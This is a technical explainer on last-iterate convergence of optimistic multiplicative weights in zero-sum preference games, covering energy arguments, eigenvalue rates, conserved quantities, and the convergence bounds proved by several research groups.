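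Cheung points out that with a fixed step size η, the classical analysis leaves an error proportional to η however long the players continue, and does not establish that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

A good average strategy is little help when the policy is stored in a neural network, because the network at the end of training is the last iterate. Tuning η doesn't fix this, since under exact MWU updates the KL divergence from a full-support equilibrium rises at every step for any step size. A policy that starts at the uniform strategy, and isn't already at equilibrium, therefore ends training further from equilibrium in KL divergence than it began. For the last iterate to converge, a learning rule has to more than cancel this drift, as the optimistic correction does.

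## How does optimism turn the drift into convergence?

Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) uses the same update as plain multiplicative weights, but with a forecast of the next payoffs instead of the current ones. For small steps, the forecast adds a term twice as large as the outward drift of a plain step and opposite in sign, so the KL divergence from a full-support equilibrium falls by about as much as it would have risen under the plain update.

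### The optimistic rule

Write π⁻ for the previous strategy, π for the current one and π′ for the next, with log-weights θ⁻, θ and θ′. In self-play, the rule is

θ′ = θ + η(2Pπ − Pπ⁻).

The bracket equals Pπ + (Pπ − Pπ⁻), the current payoffs plus their latest change. If the payoffs change by the same amount again, the bracket equals the next payoff vector. The first step has no previous strategy, so by convention π⁻ = π, which reduces that step to the plain update.

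Chen and colleagues use an equivalent two-step form with a second set of log-weights, φ, that keeps a running total of the payoffs:

θ = φ + ηPπ⁻,
φ′ = φ + ηPπ.

The first line gives the strategy that the learner plays. It counts the last payoffs a second time, as a stand-in for payoffs the learner has not seen yet. The second line then adds the payoffs against the strategy actually played. To recover the one-line form, apply the first line at the next step: θ′ = φ′ + ηPπ = φ + 2ηPπ, and φ is θ − ηPπ⁻. (Chen and colleagues print the rule more than once, and the versions disagree. The one here matches their implementation.)

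Each step of OMWU needs one new payoff vector, as in plain MWU, plus the stored previous one. According to Lazarsfeld and colleagues, Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced the general family of optimistic rules in 2013, and Daskalakis and Panageas were the first to prove that the last iterate of OMWU converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium.

In the three-response game with η = 1, the first step from the uniform strategy is the plain one from the previous section, which raised the divergence by 0.0011. The two rules part at the second step:

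| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous payoffs | −0.067 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Current payoffs | −0.069 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| Forecast | −0.071 | 0.042 | 0.016 |

Response 3 already has twice its equilibrium probability of 1/6, but it still earns a positive payoff, so plain MWU raises its probability further. Because that payoff is falling, the optimistic forecast assumes it will keep falling and raises the probability less. A plain second step would increase the divergence by another 0.0011, while the optimistic step reduces it by 0.0011, almost to its starting value.

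### Close to the equilibrium

Near a full-support equilibrium the whole calculation can be done exactly. Let δ = π − π* be the deviation from equilibrium. Since Pπ* = 0, the payoffs are simply Pδ, so they shrink in proportion to the deviation. (An equilibrium that leaves out a losing response doesn't have this property, because that response's payoff stays negative however close play gets.)

A small change in the log-weights changes each probability in proportion to its current size. To first order, a plain step is therefore

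δ′ = δ + ηMδ, where M_ab = π*_a P_ab.

The eigenvalues of M, the numbers by which it multiplies certain directions, determine what repeated steps do. They are all imaginary or zero because M becomes skew-symmetric when each entry of δ is divided by √π*_a, and skew-symmetric matrices have only such eigenvalues. This rescaling relies on full support, which makes every π*_a positive.

A pair of imaginary eigenvalues ±iω describes a rotation at ω radians per unit of time. With three responses there is one such pair, and ω² is the sum of π*_a π*_b P_ab² over the three pairs of responses. In a three-way cycle this simplifies to the product of the three margins divided by their sum. In the running example,

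ω² = (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.01,

so ω = 0.1, which gives the continuous-time cycle its length of about 63 units.

Plain MWU multiplies the rotating deviation by 1 + iηω at each step. This factor has modulus √(1 + η²ω²), or about 1 + η²ω²/2, so the deviation grows.

For OMWU the deviation depends on the last two strategies:

δ′ = δ + ηM(2δ − δ⁻).

If each step multiplies the deviation by z, then z must satisfy z² = (1 + 2iηω)z − iηω. The two solutions are

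z = (1 ± √(1 − 4η²ω²))/2 + iηω.

As long as ηω is at most 1/2, the two solutions have squared lengths (1 ± √(1 − 4η²ω²))/2, both below 1. The larger solution has length about 1 − η²ω²/2 and determines the long-run behavior. The smaller one has length about ηω, and its contribution becomes negligible within a few steps.

With η = 1 in the running example, the larger solution has length 0.9949, so the deviation shrinks by about 0.5% per step. Near equilibrium the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the deviation, so it falls by about 1% per step, or by nearly half per lap around the equilibrium.

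OMWU also spirals outwards if the step size is too large. By the same formula, the deviation shrinks only while ηω is below 1/√3, or about 0.58, which corresponds to η ≈ 5.8 in the example.

Games with more responses can have several rotations at different speeds. Each shrinks at its own rate, so for small η the slowest rotation determines how quickly play settles, while the fastest limits the step size. Zero eigenvalues correspond to directions from one equilibrium to another, and neither rule moves play along them.

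### Why the forecast points inward

A plain step drifts outward because it follows the direction of motion at the point where the step *starts*. Suppose the learner could instead use the direction of motion at the point where the step *ends*:

θ′ = θ + ηPπ′.

Numerical analysts call this an implicit step. Taken backwards, from π′ to π, it is θ = θ′ − ηPπ′, which is a plain MWU step with the sign of every payoff reversed. A plain step moves away from a full-support equilibrium whichever sign the payoffs have, because reversing them only reverses the direction of rotation. So π is further from equilibrium than π′, which means the implicit step from π to π′ moves closer to equilibrium.

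This argument works for any step size and at any distance from equilibrium. But the right-hand side contains π′, which the learner doesn't know until after taking the step, so OMWU replaces Pπ′ with the forecast 2Pπ − Pπ⁻. The forecast error is the difference between two consecutive changes in payoffs, which is of order η² when play moves smoothly. The update multiplies this error by η, making it of order η³. The implicit step's inward movement is of order η², so it exceeds the error when η is small enough.

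Lazarsfeld and colleagues base their convergence proof for harmonic games on this comparison with the implicit step. The same proof covers the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there, and uses them for the real step. Extragradient needs two payoff vectors per step, compared with one for OMWU.

The following table compares the rules near the equilibrium of the three-response game, with η = 1.

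| Rule | Payoffs used | Deviation after one step | KL divergence after one lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MWU | current | × 1.0050 | × 1.87 |
| Implicit step | next | × 0.9950 | × 0.53 |
| OMWU | forecast of next | × 0.9949 | × 0.53 |

### Energy and KL divergence

The eigenvalue calculation holds only near the equilibrium, where the dynamics are almost linear. To cover the rest of the strategy space, Lazarsfeld and colleagues follow the log-weights instead of the probabilities. They define the energy of a set of log-weights as

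F(θ) = log Σ_a exp(θ_a),

and work with the sum of the two players' energies. In self-play the players are identical, so one energy is enough.

The gradient of the energy F is the strategy π. In continuous time, the log-weights move in the direction Pπ, which is perpendicular to π because πᵀPπ = 0. Play therefore moves along a contour line of F. Lazarsfeld and colleagues call this a skew-gradient flow. Plain MWU takes a straight step along the tangent to the contour, which can only increase F because F is convex. This increase is the drift. OMWU adds the correction ηP(π − π⁻) to the straight step.

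**From energy to divergence.** The softmax formula gives log π_a = θ_a − F(θ), so

KL(π*‖π) = Σ_a π*_a log π*_a − Σ_a π*_a θ_a + F(θ).

The first sum is constant. The second changes only when the log-weights do, and every update to the log-weights is built from vectors of the form Pσ, where σ is a strategy. If π* has full support, then Pπ* = 0, so π*ᵀPσ = 0 and the second sum is constant too. The KL divergence then changes by exactly as much as the energy. This holds for every full-support equilibrium simultaneously.

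In the three-response game, a learner who starts with all log-weights at zero has energy log 3 ≈ 1.0986. The lowest energy the learner can reach is the entropy of the equilibrium strategy π*, −Σ_a π*_a log π*_a ≈ 1.0114. The difference, 0.0872, is the KL divergence KL(π* ‖ uniform).

The equality fails in the four-response game with the bad response. There π*ᵀPσ = 0.4σ₄, so the second sum keeps changing while the fourth response has positive probability, and energy no longer measures the distance from equilibrium.

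**Why energy falls.** The change in energy over one optimistic step has two main parts. One comes from the slope of F, and is the step multiplied by the gradient:

η πᵀ(2Pπ − Pπ⁻) = −η πᵀPπ⁻.

The term Pπ drops out because a strategy breaks even against itself. This leaves −η times the payoff of the current strategy against the previous one, π⁻. That payoff is normally positive, since the last step moved probability towards responses that did well against π⁻. The payoff is about η times the variance of the payoffs, so the slope contributes about −η² times the variance.

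The other part comes from the curvature of F and is the same outward drift as in plain MWU, about +η²/2 times the variance. Together, the two parts add up to about −η²/2 times the variance. In the second step of the example, the slope contributes −0.0022 and the curvature +0.0011, for a net change of −0.0011.

This calculation ignores higher-order terms, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that for a small enough step size these cannot spoil the result. From the second step onwards, the fall in energy always lies between

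(1/20) × η² × variance and (5/4) × η² × variance.

The hard part of the proof is controlling the error terms near the boundary, where the variance can be tiny. Lazarsfeld and colleagues bound the errors as a fraction of the variance, because errors within a fixed bound could still exceed the fall in energy there. They show that if no log-weight changes by more than α, the variance of any fixed list of payoffs changes by at most a factor of exp(2α). A small step size keeps α small everywhere, so the curvature of F hardly changes within a step, even when some response has a probability of one in a million.

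The first step is an exception because it is a plain step and can raise the energy. In their work on harmonic games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that this rise is at most η² times the variance when the step size is small enough.

**From falling energy to convergence.** Nothing in the calculation of the fall itself uses full support. It relies on skew-symmetry, and the energy falls in the four-response game as well. Full support is needed to turn the falling energy into convergence, and it does so in three ways:

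- It makes energy equal to KL divergence up to a constant, so falling energy means that play is approaching the equilibrium.
- It keeps play away from the boundary. Since the divergence is unbounded there, a learner whose divergence stays bounded can never come close to abandoning a response. For small steps from the uniform strategy in the three-response game, this argument keeps the probability of response 3 above about 0.001.
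- It gives the energy a lowest value that play can reach, attained at an equilibrium in the interior.

The energy is bounded below, so its total decrease is finite, and the variance of the payoffs must tend to zero. Away from the boundary, the variance is zero only at an equilibrium. Play therefore gets arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria. How fast it does so depends on how small the variance can become along the way.

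The proof requires the step size η to be at most 1/(216σ + 36), where σ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. In the three-response game, σ ≈ 0.37, which limits η to about 1/117. Near the equilibrium, a step of this size shrinks the deviation by less than one part in two million. The eigenvalue calculation allows steps almost 700 times larger, so the limit is due more to the proof than to the algorithm.

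Chen and colleagues allow much larger steps by using a different quantity, which they adapt from earlier work by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues. Let ρ be the strategy given by the running-total log-weights φ, and let L be the largest absolute payoff. They define

Θ = KL(π*‖ρ) + 4η²L² KL(ρ‖π⁻).

The first term is the distance from equilibrium. The second measures how far the running total has moved from the strategy last played, which limits how wrong the forecast can be. Chen and colleagues show that each step lowers Θ by at least

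(1 − 4η²L²) × (KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ′‖π)).

This is positive whenever ηL < 1/2 and the strategies are still changing. In the three-response game L = 0.3, so the first condition holds for any η below 5/3, including the example's η = 1. The divergence of ρ from equilibrium might still rise in an individual step, but only if the second term of Θ falls by more.

### Which equilibrium does play reach?

When a game has many equilibria, OMWU converges to the one closest to its starting strategy, because each update changes the KL divergence from every equilibrium by the same amount, the change in energy. The amounts are equal because every equilibrium ties with every strategy.

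If one equilibrium starts closer than another, it therefore stays closer by the same margin. Chen and colleagues call the equilibrium closest to a strategy its KL projection, and show that this projection does not change during play. If play converges to an equilibrium, its divergence from that equilibrium goes to zero, so the limit must be the closest one. The limit is then the projection of the starting strategy, which we can compute before play begins.

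In the three-response game with an exact copy of response 3, the equilibria differ only in how they divide a probability of 1/6 between the two copies. When OMWU starts from the uniform strategy, the divergence is initially 0.259 for the equilibrium that splits this probability evenly and 0.375 for the one that gives it all to the original. As OMWU converges to the even split, the first divergence falls to zero, and the second falls by the same 0.259, to 0.116.

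We can see more directly why play ends at the even split. The original and the copy have identical payoffs against every opposing strategy, so each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Since the two probabilities start equal, they remain equal.

A uniform start always leads to the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the one that spreads its probability most evenly. This follows because, for n responses, the divergence KL(π*‖u) is log n minus the entropy of π*.

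The fixed ratio between a response and its copy is one case of a general conservation law. Let r be any vector whose entries sum to zero and for which Pr = 0, which makes it a direction from one equilibrium towards another. Then

Σ_a r_a log π_a

never changes. An update adds a multiple of rᵀPσ to it, which is zero, and rescaling has no effect because the entries of r sum to zero. For the cloned response, r = (0, 0, 1, −1), and the conserved quantity is the logarithm of the ratio between the two copies. The number of independent quantities of this kind equals the dimension of the set of equilibria.

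These quantities are enough to single out one equilibrium. Suppose two full-support equilibria π and σ agreed on all of them. Their difference π − σ is itself a valid choice of r, so

Σ_a (π_a − σ_a)(log π_a − log σ_a) = 0.

The two brackets in each term always have the same sign, so every term is zero and π = σ. Lazarsfeld and colleagues use a version of this argument to show that OMWU has a single limit even when a game has many equilibria. In their earlier energy-based proof, they assumed that the equilibrium was unique.

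Conserved quantities also matter in games without duplicates. Suppose four responses form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, all by the same margin. People split evenly between 1 and 3, and between 2 and 4. The equilibria are all the strategies with π₁ = π₃ and π₂ = π₄. At every step, response 1 gains as much log-weight as response 3 loses, and the same holds for 2 and 4, so the ratio π₁π₃ / (π₂π₄) never changes.

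OMWU converges to 1/4 on each response if it starts from the uniform strategy, where this ratio is 1. If it starts at (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) instead, the ratio is 2, so in the limit responses 1 and 3 must each be √2 times as likely as responses 2 and 4, which gives about (0.293, 0.207, 0.293, 0.207). Response 1's initial extra probability ends up shared equally with response 3, and further training does not remove it.

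## How fast is the convergence, and what sets the speed?

The speed depends on the smallest equilibrium probability, ε, and on how strongly payoffs change when play leaves equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows as a fixed power of 1/ε. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove an upper bound that is exponential in 1/ε and a lower bound that they describe as matching. These results can both hold because the lower bound covers only the first 1/ε steps.

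### The speed close to equilibrium

The eigenvalue calculation for OMWU gives the exact long-run speed, which we can use to check the theorems. For a small step size η, the KL divergence near a full-support equilibrium falls by a fraction η²ω² per step, where ω is the speed of the slowest rotation. In a three-way cycle, ω² is the product of the three margins divided by their sum. The margins also determine the equilibrium probabilities, so we can work out how ω depends on ε.

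If two of the three contests are unanimous, with margins of 1/2, and the third has a small margin m, one response gets probability ε = m/(1 + m), the other two share the rest equally, and ω² is exactly ε/4. If only one contest is unanimous and the other two have margin m, one response gets nearly all the probability, the other two each get ε ≈ 2m, and ω² is about ε²/4.

With ε = 0.01 and η = 1/2, the divergence halves about every 1,100 steps in the first game and about every 110,000 steps in the second. An equilibrium near a corner of the strategy space therefore takes much longer to reach than one near an edge, but in both cases the time grows only as a power of 1/ε.

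### A polynomial bound for preference games

Chen and colleagues' theorem uses three constants. The first, ε, is the smallest probability in π*, the equilibrium closest to the starting strategy. The second, L, is the largest absolute entry of P. The third, C, measures how strongly payoffs react to a departure from equilibrium:

C = min_π (largest absolute entry of Pπ) / Σ_a |π_a − p_a|,

where π ranges over all strategies that are not equilibria and p is the equilibrium closest to π in KL divergence. If C is small, a strategy can be far from every equilibrium while every response earns almost nothing against it, which gives the learner little to react to.

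In the running three-response game, C = 0.15. Moving one percentage point of probability from response 1 to response 3 at equilibrium changes the probabilities by 0.02 in total and creates payoffs of size 0.003, a ratio of 0.15. No other change gives a lower ratio.

The theorem covers any step size with ηL < 1/2. It says that there is a burn-in time T such that, for every t ≥ T,

KL(π*‖ρ_t) ≤ ε exp(−c η²ε³C² (t − T)).

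Here ρ_t is the strategy given by the running-total log-weights, and c is a positive constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If D is the starting divergence and n the number of responses, the burn-in time is at most of order

D³ (ηL)² n² / ((1 − 4η²L²) C⁴ε⁶),

times a further factor that matters only when η is extremely small. This formula can't be exactly right as printed. Doubling every payoff and halving η leaves play unchanged, but it divides the bound by 16. Replacing C with ηC would remove the inconsistency without changing the power of ε.

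For the three-response game with η = 1, the formula gives a burn-in of about 77,000 steps, up to an unspecified constant. But a run started from the uniform strategy has no burn-in, because the burn-in ends once the quantity Θ from the convergence proof drops below ε = 1/6, and Θ starts at 0.087. The predicted rate is also too slow, since η²ε³C² is about 0.0001, while the divergence actually falls by about 1% per step.

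The improvement over earlier constants is still very large. According to Chen and colleagues, the analysis by Wei and colleagues gives a rate proportional to n^(−3/ε) and a burn-in proportional to n^(4/ε). In the three-response game, n^(3/ε) is about 390 million, compared with 216 for 1/ε³. For the burn-in, n^(4/ε) is about 280 billion, compared with 46,656 for 1/ε⁶.

A polynomial bound can still be too large to be useful in a large game. With n = 100 responses, the smallest probability ε is at most 1/100, so the factor n²/ε⁶ is at least 10¹⁶.

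### How rare responses come back

The hard part of Chen and colleagues' proof is the burn-in, when some responses may have almost no probability. They track

K = max_a ρ_a |η(Pπ)_a|,

the largest product of a response's probability and the change its payoff makes to its log-weight. If a much-played response has a sizeable payoff, K is large, the step moves a lot of probability, and Θ falls by at least a constant times K².

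Θ changes slowly when the responses played most often have nearly equal payoffs and only rarely played ones have large payoffs. Suppose that in the three-response game, response 1 is played with probability almost 1, and responses 2 and 3 with probability one in a million each. Response 3 earns 0.3 and response 2 earns −0.1, but with η = 1, K is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so Θ barely moves.

Response 3's probability still grows quickly, by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, per step, so it reaches a sizeable share after about 46 steps. In general, the number of steps needed is about log(1/π_a) / (η × payoff), so a starting probability of one in a trillion instead of one in a million only doubles it.

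To measure this hidden progress, Chen and colleagues add a second quantity. In the sign convention used here it is

Φ = Σ_a log(π*_a/ρ_a) η(Pρ)_a / (Θ + 2/e)².

A response that is far too rare and has a positive payoff adds a large amount to the sum. As its log-probability grows, the sum shrinks by roughly the total of the squared log-weight changes. In the example, the sum starts near 2.3 and falls by about 0.1 per step while response 1 dominates.

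A weighted combination of Θ and Φ therefore falls whether the large payoffs belong to common responses or rare ones. While Θ is at least ε, each step lowers the combination by at least an amount proportional to

(1 − 4η²L²) C⁴ε⁶ / (η²L²n² (Θ + 2/e)²).

Each step makes less progress when Θ is large. Adding up the time the steps take gives the cube of the starting divergence that appears in the burn-in bound.

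Several steps of the argument rely on ε > 0, including the one showing that some rare response wins. Because π* ties with every strategy, Σ_a π*_a(Pπ)_a = 0. If some response has a payoff of −u, the positive terms in this sum must total at least εu, so some other response has a payoff of at least εu. When the common responses nearly tie, that other response must be rare.

Another is a limit on how rare a response can become. Chen and colleagues show that

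ε Σ_a |log π*_a − log π_a| ≤ KL(π*‖π) + 2/e,

so a bounded divergence keeps every log-probability above a fixed level, and the wait for a winning response has a limit. If π*_a were zero, the divergence would put no limit on how small π_a could get, and the wait could be arbitrarily long.

Once Θ is below ε, no response can be much rarer than in π*, and K alone determines the rate. In the worst case, the rarest response has the largest payoff, so K is about ηε times that payoff. Squaring K gives two factors of ε, and the third comes from converting KL divergence into a difference in probabilities, which is at least about 2√(εΘ).

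Chen and colleagues say that neither stage of their analysis is tight. The three-way cycles above suggest that the final rate scales as ε². The energy argument gives the same scaling, because the variance of the payoffs weights each squared payoff by the response's probability only once.

The burn-in bound deserves some caution. The proof outline in the main text is coherent, but the detailed proof in the appendix omits Φ from the definition of the combined quantity and gives the reciprocal of the correct final exponent.

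### A guarantee for every step

Lazarsfeld and colleagues take a different route to a rate. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games of any size with a unique equilibrium that has full support. It bounds the divergence, summed over both players, after each single step from the second onwards:

KL_{t+1} ≤ KL_t × (1 − η²σ²w²/20).

Here w is the smallest probability that either player currently gives to any action. The constant σ, which plays a similar role to C, is the smallest factor by which the payoff matrix stretches a change of strategy, ignoring any change that raises all of a player's payoffs equally.

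The proof uses the earlier result that each step lowers the energy by at least η²/20 times the variance of the payoffs, and a new inequality showing that this variance is at least σ²w² times the divergence. In the three-response game, σ ≈ 0.35, and w = 1/6 near equilibrium. The theorem therefore guarantees a fall of about 0.00017η² times the divergence per step, which is 1/60 of the actual fall.

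The two constants are independent. Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct games with a uniform equilibrium and σ as small as we like, and others with σ = 1/2 and an equilibrium arbitrarily close to a corner.

To get a rate that doesn't depend on the path of play, they replace w with the lowest value it could ever take. Let Λ be the cross-entropy of the starting strategies relative to the equilibrium, which is the sum over both players' actions of the equilibrium probability times log(1/starting probability). The same sum for the current strategies equals the current divergence plus a constant, so it can't rise much above Λ. Any single action contributes at least ε times the logarithm of 1 over its current probability, which means that w stays above roughly e^(−Λ/ε). The resulting bound is

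KL_{t+1} ≤ 2 KL_0 exp(−(1/20) η²σ² e^(−2Λ/ε) t).

The exponential factor comes only from this last replacement. In the three-response game started from the uniform strategy, Λ = 2 log 3 and e^(−2Λ/ε) is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹². But for small steps, every probability stays above about 0.05, so w² is never much below 0.0025.

### Does the lower bound rule out polynomial time?

Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove that play can be exponentially slow. For any horizon T of at least 3, they construct a 2×2 game in which each player's equilibrium probabilities are 1 − ε and ε, and a set of starting points with divergence at most 6, such that

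KL_t ≥ KL_0 exp(−40η² e^(−1/ε) t) for every t up to T.

They call their rate optimal on this basis. But the proof sets ε = 1/T, so the theorem describes a different game for each horizon T and covers only the first 1/ε steps of each. It doesn't show that play in a fixed game stays slow as the number of steps grows.

The starting points are also extreme, with each player putting probability between e^(−3/ε) and e^(−2/ε) on the rare action. Neither player can change the odds between two actions by more than a constant factor per step, so after 1/ε steps both rare actions still have probability below e^(−1/ε). The variance of the payoffs is tiny throughout, and the divergence hardly changes.

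Play eventually leaves the corner. While the second player stays there, the odds of the first player's rare action grow by a factor of about e^(ηε) per step, so the action takes roughly 2/(ηε²) to 3/(ηε²) steps to recover. With ε = 0.05 and η = 1/250, that is 200,000 to 300,000 steps. If the rate in the lower bound continued forever, the divergence would take about 500 billion steps to halve.

The lower bound is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem because a burn-in of order 1/ε⁶ is far longer than 1/ε steps. It would even be consistent with a bound of 2 KL_0 exp(−εt/2), which still exceeds KL_0 at t = 1/ε. However, the lower bound establishes that no guarantee for each individual step can avoid the exponential factor.

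The difference between the game classes matters less than it seems, because we can turn any two-player zero-sum game into a preference game by letting each player choose both a row and a column and play both roles at once. Choosing (i, j) against (k, l) then earns A_il − A_kj. The 2×2 example is not itself a preference game, since a preference game with two responses has a full-support equilibrium only if people split evenly.

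This matrix is skew-symmetric, and scaling its entries to lie between −1/2 and 1/2 makes it a preference matrix. If a learner in self-play starts by choosing the row and column independently, OMWU keeps the two choices independent and, with η rescaled to match, updates each exactly as in the original game. The slow start therefore also occurs in a preference game with four responses, where the smallest equilibrium probability is ε² instead of ε.

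The best evidence that the long-run time is polynomial, at least in small games, is in an appendix by Lazarsfeld and colleagues. They follow OMWU from the uniform strategies in 2×2 games like the one above, with ε at most 1/10. In every stretch of about 40/(ηε²) steps, both players' smallest probabilities are above ε/3 on at least 1/η steps. Those steps alone shrink the divergence enough to finish the slow phase in a time of order log(1/ε)/(η²ε⁴). After that, the divergence falls by a fraction of order η²ε² per step.

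The table compares how the guarantees depend on ε, leaving out the other constants.

| Result | Games | Burn-in | Fall in KL per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | unique equilibrium, uniform start | n^(4/ε) | n^(−3/ε) |
| Chen and colleagues | preference games with a full-support equilibrium | 1/ε⁶ | ε³ |
| Lazarsfeld and colleagues, any size | unique full-support equilibrium | none | e^(−2Λ/ε) |
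| Lazarsfeld and colleagues, 2×2 | ε ≤ 1/10 for both players, uniform start | log(1/ε)/ε⁴ | ε² |
| Eigenvalue calculation | the two families of three-way cycles above | applies only near equilibrium | ε or ε² |

### No last-iterate rate holds for every game

All these rates depend on the game. A uniform rate would depend only on the number of steps and the number of actions, so it would hold whatever the value of ε. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that OMWU has no such rate for its last iterate. For every horizon T, there is a 2×2 game in which the duality gap after T steps is still above a fixed constant.

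A version of their example has these payoffs for the first player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −ε/2 | ε/2 |
| Row 2 | (1 − ε)/2 | −(1 − ε)/2 |

At equilibrium the first player chooses row 1 with probability 1 − ε, and the second player mixes evenly. Suppose both start from the uniform strategy. Column 2 is then better for the second player, so she moves towards it. This makes row 1 better for the first player, who soon plays it almost all the time. Column 1 is now better for the second player, but only by ε, so she needs on the order of 1/(ηε) steps to move back.

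During that time, row 1's lead in log-weight keeps growing. Once column 1 becomes the more common choice, row 2 earns more than row 1, but the first player can't return to row 2 until row 1's lead is gone. By then the second player has moved well past an even mix. Row 2's probability rises sharply to about one half, and for a small step size the players are almost back where they started, with a duality gap of about 1/4.

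The whole lap takes about 5/(ηε) steps, so for any large T we can choose ε to make the lap end at step T. This happens because, as the paper's title suggests, the log-weights are running totals that never discount old payoffs.

The duality gap varies a great deal over the lap. For roughly the first half, apart from the opening steps, the second player chooses column 2 more often than column 1. The first player then almost always chooses row 1, her best reply, and the second player could gain at most ε by switching to column 1, so the gap is at most about ε. Once the second player chooses column 1 more often, the first player would do better with row 2, and the gap climbs to about 0.4 before the probability of row 2 recovers. This variation suggests looking at the best iterate, the strategy pair with the smallest gap among those played so far.

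Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in every 2×2 game with a full-support equilibrium and payoffs between −1 and 1, the best iterate from the uniform start has a gap of at most order √(log T / T). The previous bound was of order T^(−1/6). They conjecture that the new rate also holds in larger games, but their proof tracks the path of play in detail, which is much harder with more actions.

The proof divides the possible horizons into three ranges. Let a and b be the two players' smallest equilibrium probabilities, with a ≤ b.

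- When T is below about 40/(ηab), some iterate has a gap of order a or 1/(ηT), whichever is larger.
- From there up to a time of order log(1/b)/(ηab)², some iterate has a gap of order ab.
- For longer horizons, the last iterate itself has a gap of at most order exp(−η√T/2).

In each range, the limits on T turn these bounds into one that no longer depends on a or b.

No similar guarantee is possible for KL divergence. For any T ≥ 2, Lazarsfeld and colleagues give a 2×2 game in which every iterate up to step T has a divergence of at least 1/9 from equilibrium. Both players' equilibrium probabilities are again 1 − ε and ε, but now ε = 1/(6e^T), which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 20.

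The players don't reach equilibrium within T steps because the first player's log-odds change by less than 1 per step, which is too slow to raise the probability of her main action to 1 − 3ε in that time. Until she reaches that probability, the second player has no reason to move towards his own main action, so he never plays it more than half the time, although his equilibrium probability for it is almost 1. The duality gap can still become small, because the second player's error lets the first player gain only about ε when she is close to her equilibrium strategy.

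The starting point also affects the duality gap. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that if play can start near the boundary, there are games in which every iterate up to step T has a gap of at least 1/6. In other games, every iterate has a gap of order 1/T but a KL divergence of at least 1/6.

### Linear rates with many equilibria

Lazarsfeld and colleagues' theorem for two-player games assumes a unique equilibrium. Their later work on harmonic games removes this assumption and allows any number of players. For OMWU in a two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium, it gives

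KL_{t+1} ≤ 2 KL_0 exp(−γη²t),

where the divergence is from the equilibrium closest to the starting strategies. The same rate holds for the extragradient version, and the general theorem covers several other regularisers in place of entropy.

The equilibrium doesn't have to be unique for convergence to be linear, because the conserved quantities ensure that play from a given starting point can reach only one equilibrium. Near that equilibrium, in the directions play can move, the payoff differences are at least proportional to the distance from it, as a linear rate requires.

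With three or more players, payoffs can depend on products of several players' probabilities, and these products might vanish faster than the distance does. The theorem includes a regularity condition to rule this out. The condition always holds when each player's payoff is a sum of two-player interactions, so every two-player zero-sum game satisfies it.

The bound holds from the first iteration, but it requires a step size of at most 1/880, and often a much smaller one. The constant γ is positive and depends on the game and the starting point, but it has no explicit formula in terms of ε. The theorem therefore independently supports Chen and colleagues' claim of linear convergence without assuming a unique equilibrium, but not their powers of ε.

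## Is full support necessary for convergence?

Convergence does not require full support. Orabona (2026) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that OMWU converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, provided the step size is small enough and every action starts with positive probability. When a game has many equilibria, having one with full support also gives a linear rate and a way to work out in advance which equilibrium play will reach. If no equilibrium has full support, researchers have proved a linear rate for OMWU only when the equilibrium is unique.

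### Games with a single equilibrium

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, showed that OMWU converges from the uniform strategies whenever the equilibrium is unique, whichever actions it uses. Near the equilibrium, the actions it uses spiral inwards just as they do in a full-support game. Each step multiplies the probability of an unused action by about

exp(η × (its payoff against the equilibrium − the value of the game)).

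If the action earns strictly less than the value, this factor is below 1 and the action dies out exponentially.

In a preference game, each response is either used by some equilibrium or strictly beaten by one. If there is only one equilibrium, it therefore strictly beats every response outside its support, so those responses earn strictly less against it than the responses it uses.

In the four-response game, where a bad response loses to each member of the cycle with probability 0.9, the bad response earns −0.4 against the equilibrium. With η = 1, its probability falls by about a third per step. The other three responses approach their equilibrium probabilities by only about 0.5% per step, so the bad response has almost no effect on how long convergence takes.

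A small margin slows convergence more. In the game where a near-copy of response 3 loses to the original with probability 0.51, the equilibrium is also unique, so OMWU converges there too. But the near-copy earns only −0.0017 against that equilibrium, so its probability takes about 420 steps to halve, while the deviation among the other responses takes about 140.

Learning dynamics converge faster in some games without full support than in games with it. For example, a Condorcet winner beats every other response, so the players' strategies don't rotate around the equilibrium. If the winner's smallest margin is m and the step size is η, the KL divergence eventually falls by a fraction of about ηm per step. At a full-support equilibrium the fraction is of order η², so reducing the step size slows convergence much more than it does with a Condorcet winner.

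Daskalakis and Panageas gave no convergence rate, and their proof needs extremely small steps. For the four-response game, one condition in the proof requires the step size η to be below about 2 × 10⁻²². In their experiments on random games with up to 250 actions per player, they used a step size of 0.01.

In *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) kept the uniqueness assumption but allowed any step size up to 1/8 for payoffs between −1 and 1. They proved that the KL divergence falls at least as fast as a multiple of 1/t at first, and at a linear rate once play is close to equilibrium. Chen and colleagues later removed the exponential dependence on 1/ε from these rates for preference games with a full-support equilibrium.

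A unique equilibrium is also robust to small errors in the payoffs. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the fact that, after a small enough change in the payoffs, the game still has an equilibrium with the same support, and the actions outside it still earn strictly less.

### Unused actions that tie

Suppose again that people split evenly between responses 1 and 2, and between responses 1 and 3, but prefer response 2 to response 3 with probability 0.6. Always giving response 1 is an equilibrium, and responses 2 and 3 both tie with it. The equilibria are all the mixtures of responses 1 and 2.

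A tie like this always comes with other equilibria, since some other equilibrium must either use the tied response or strictly beat it.

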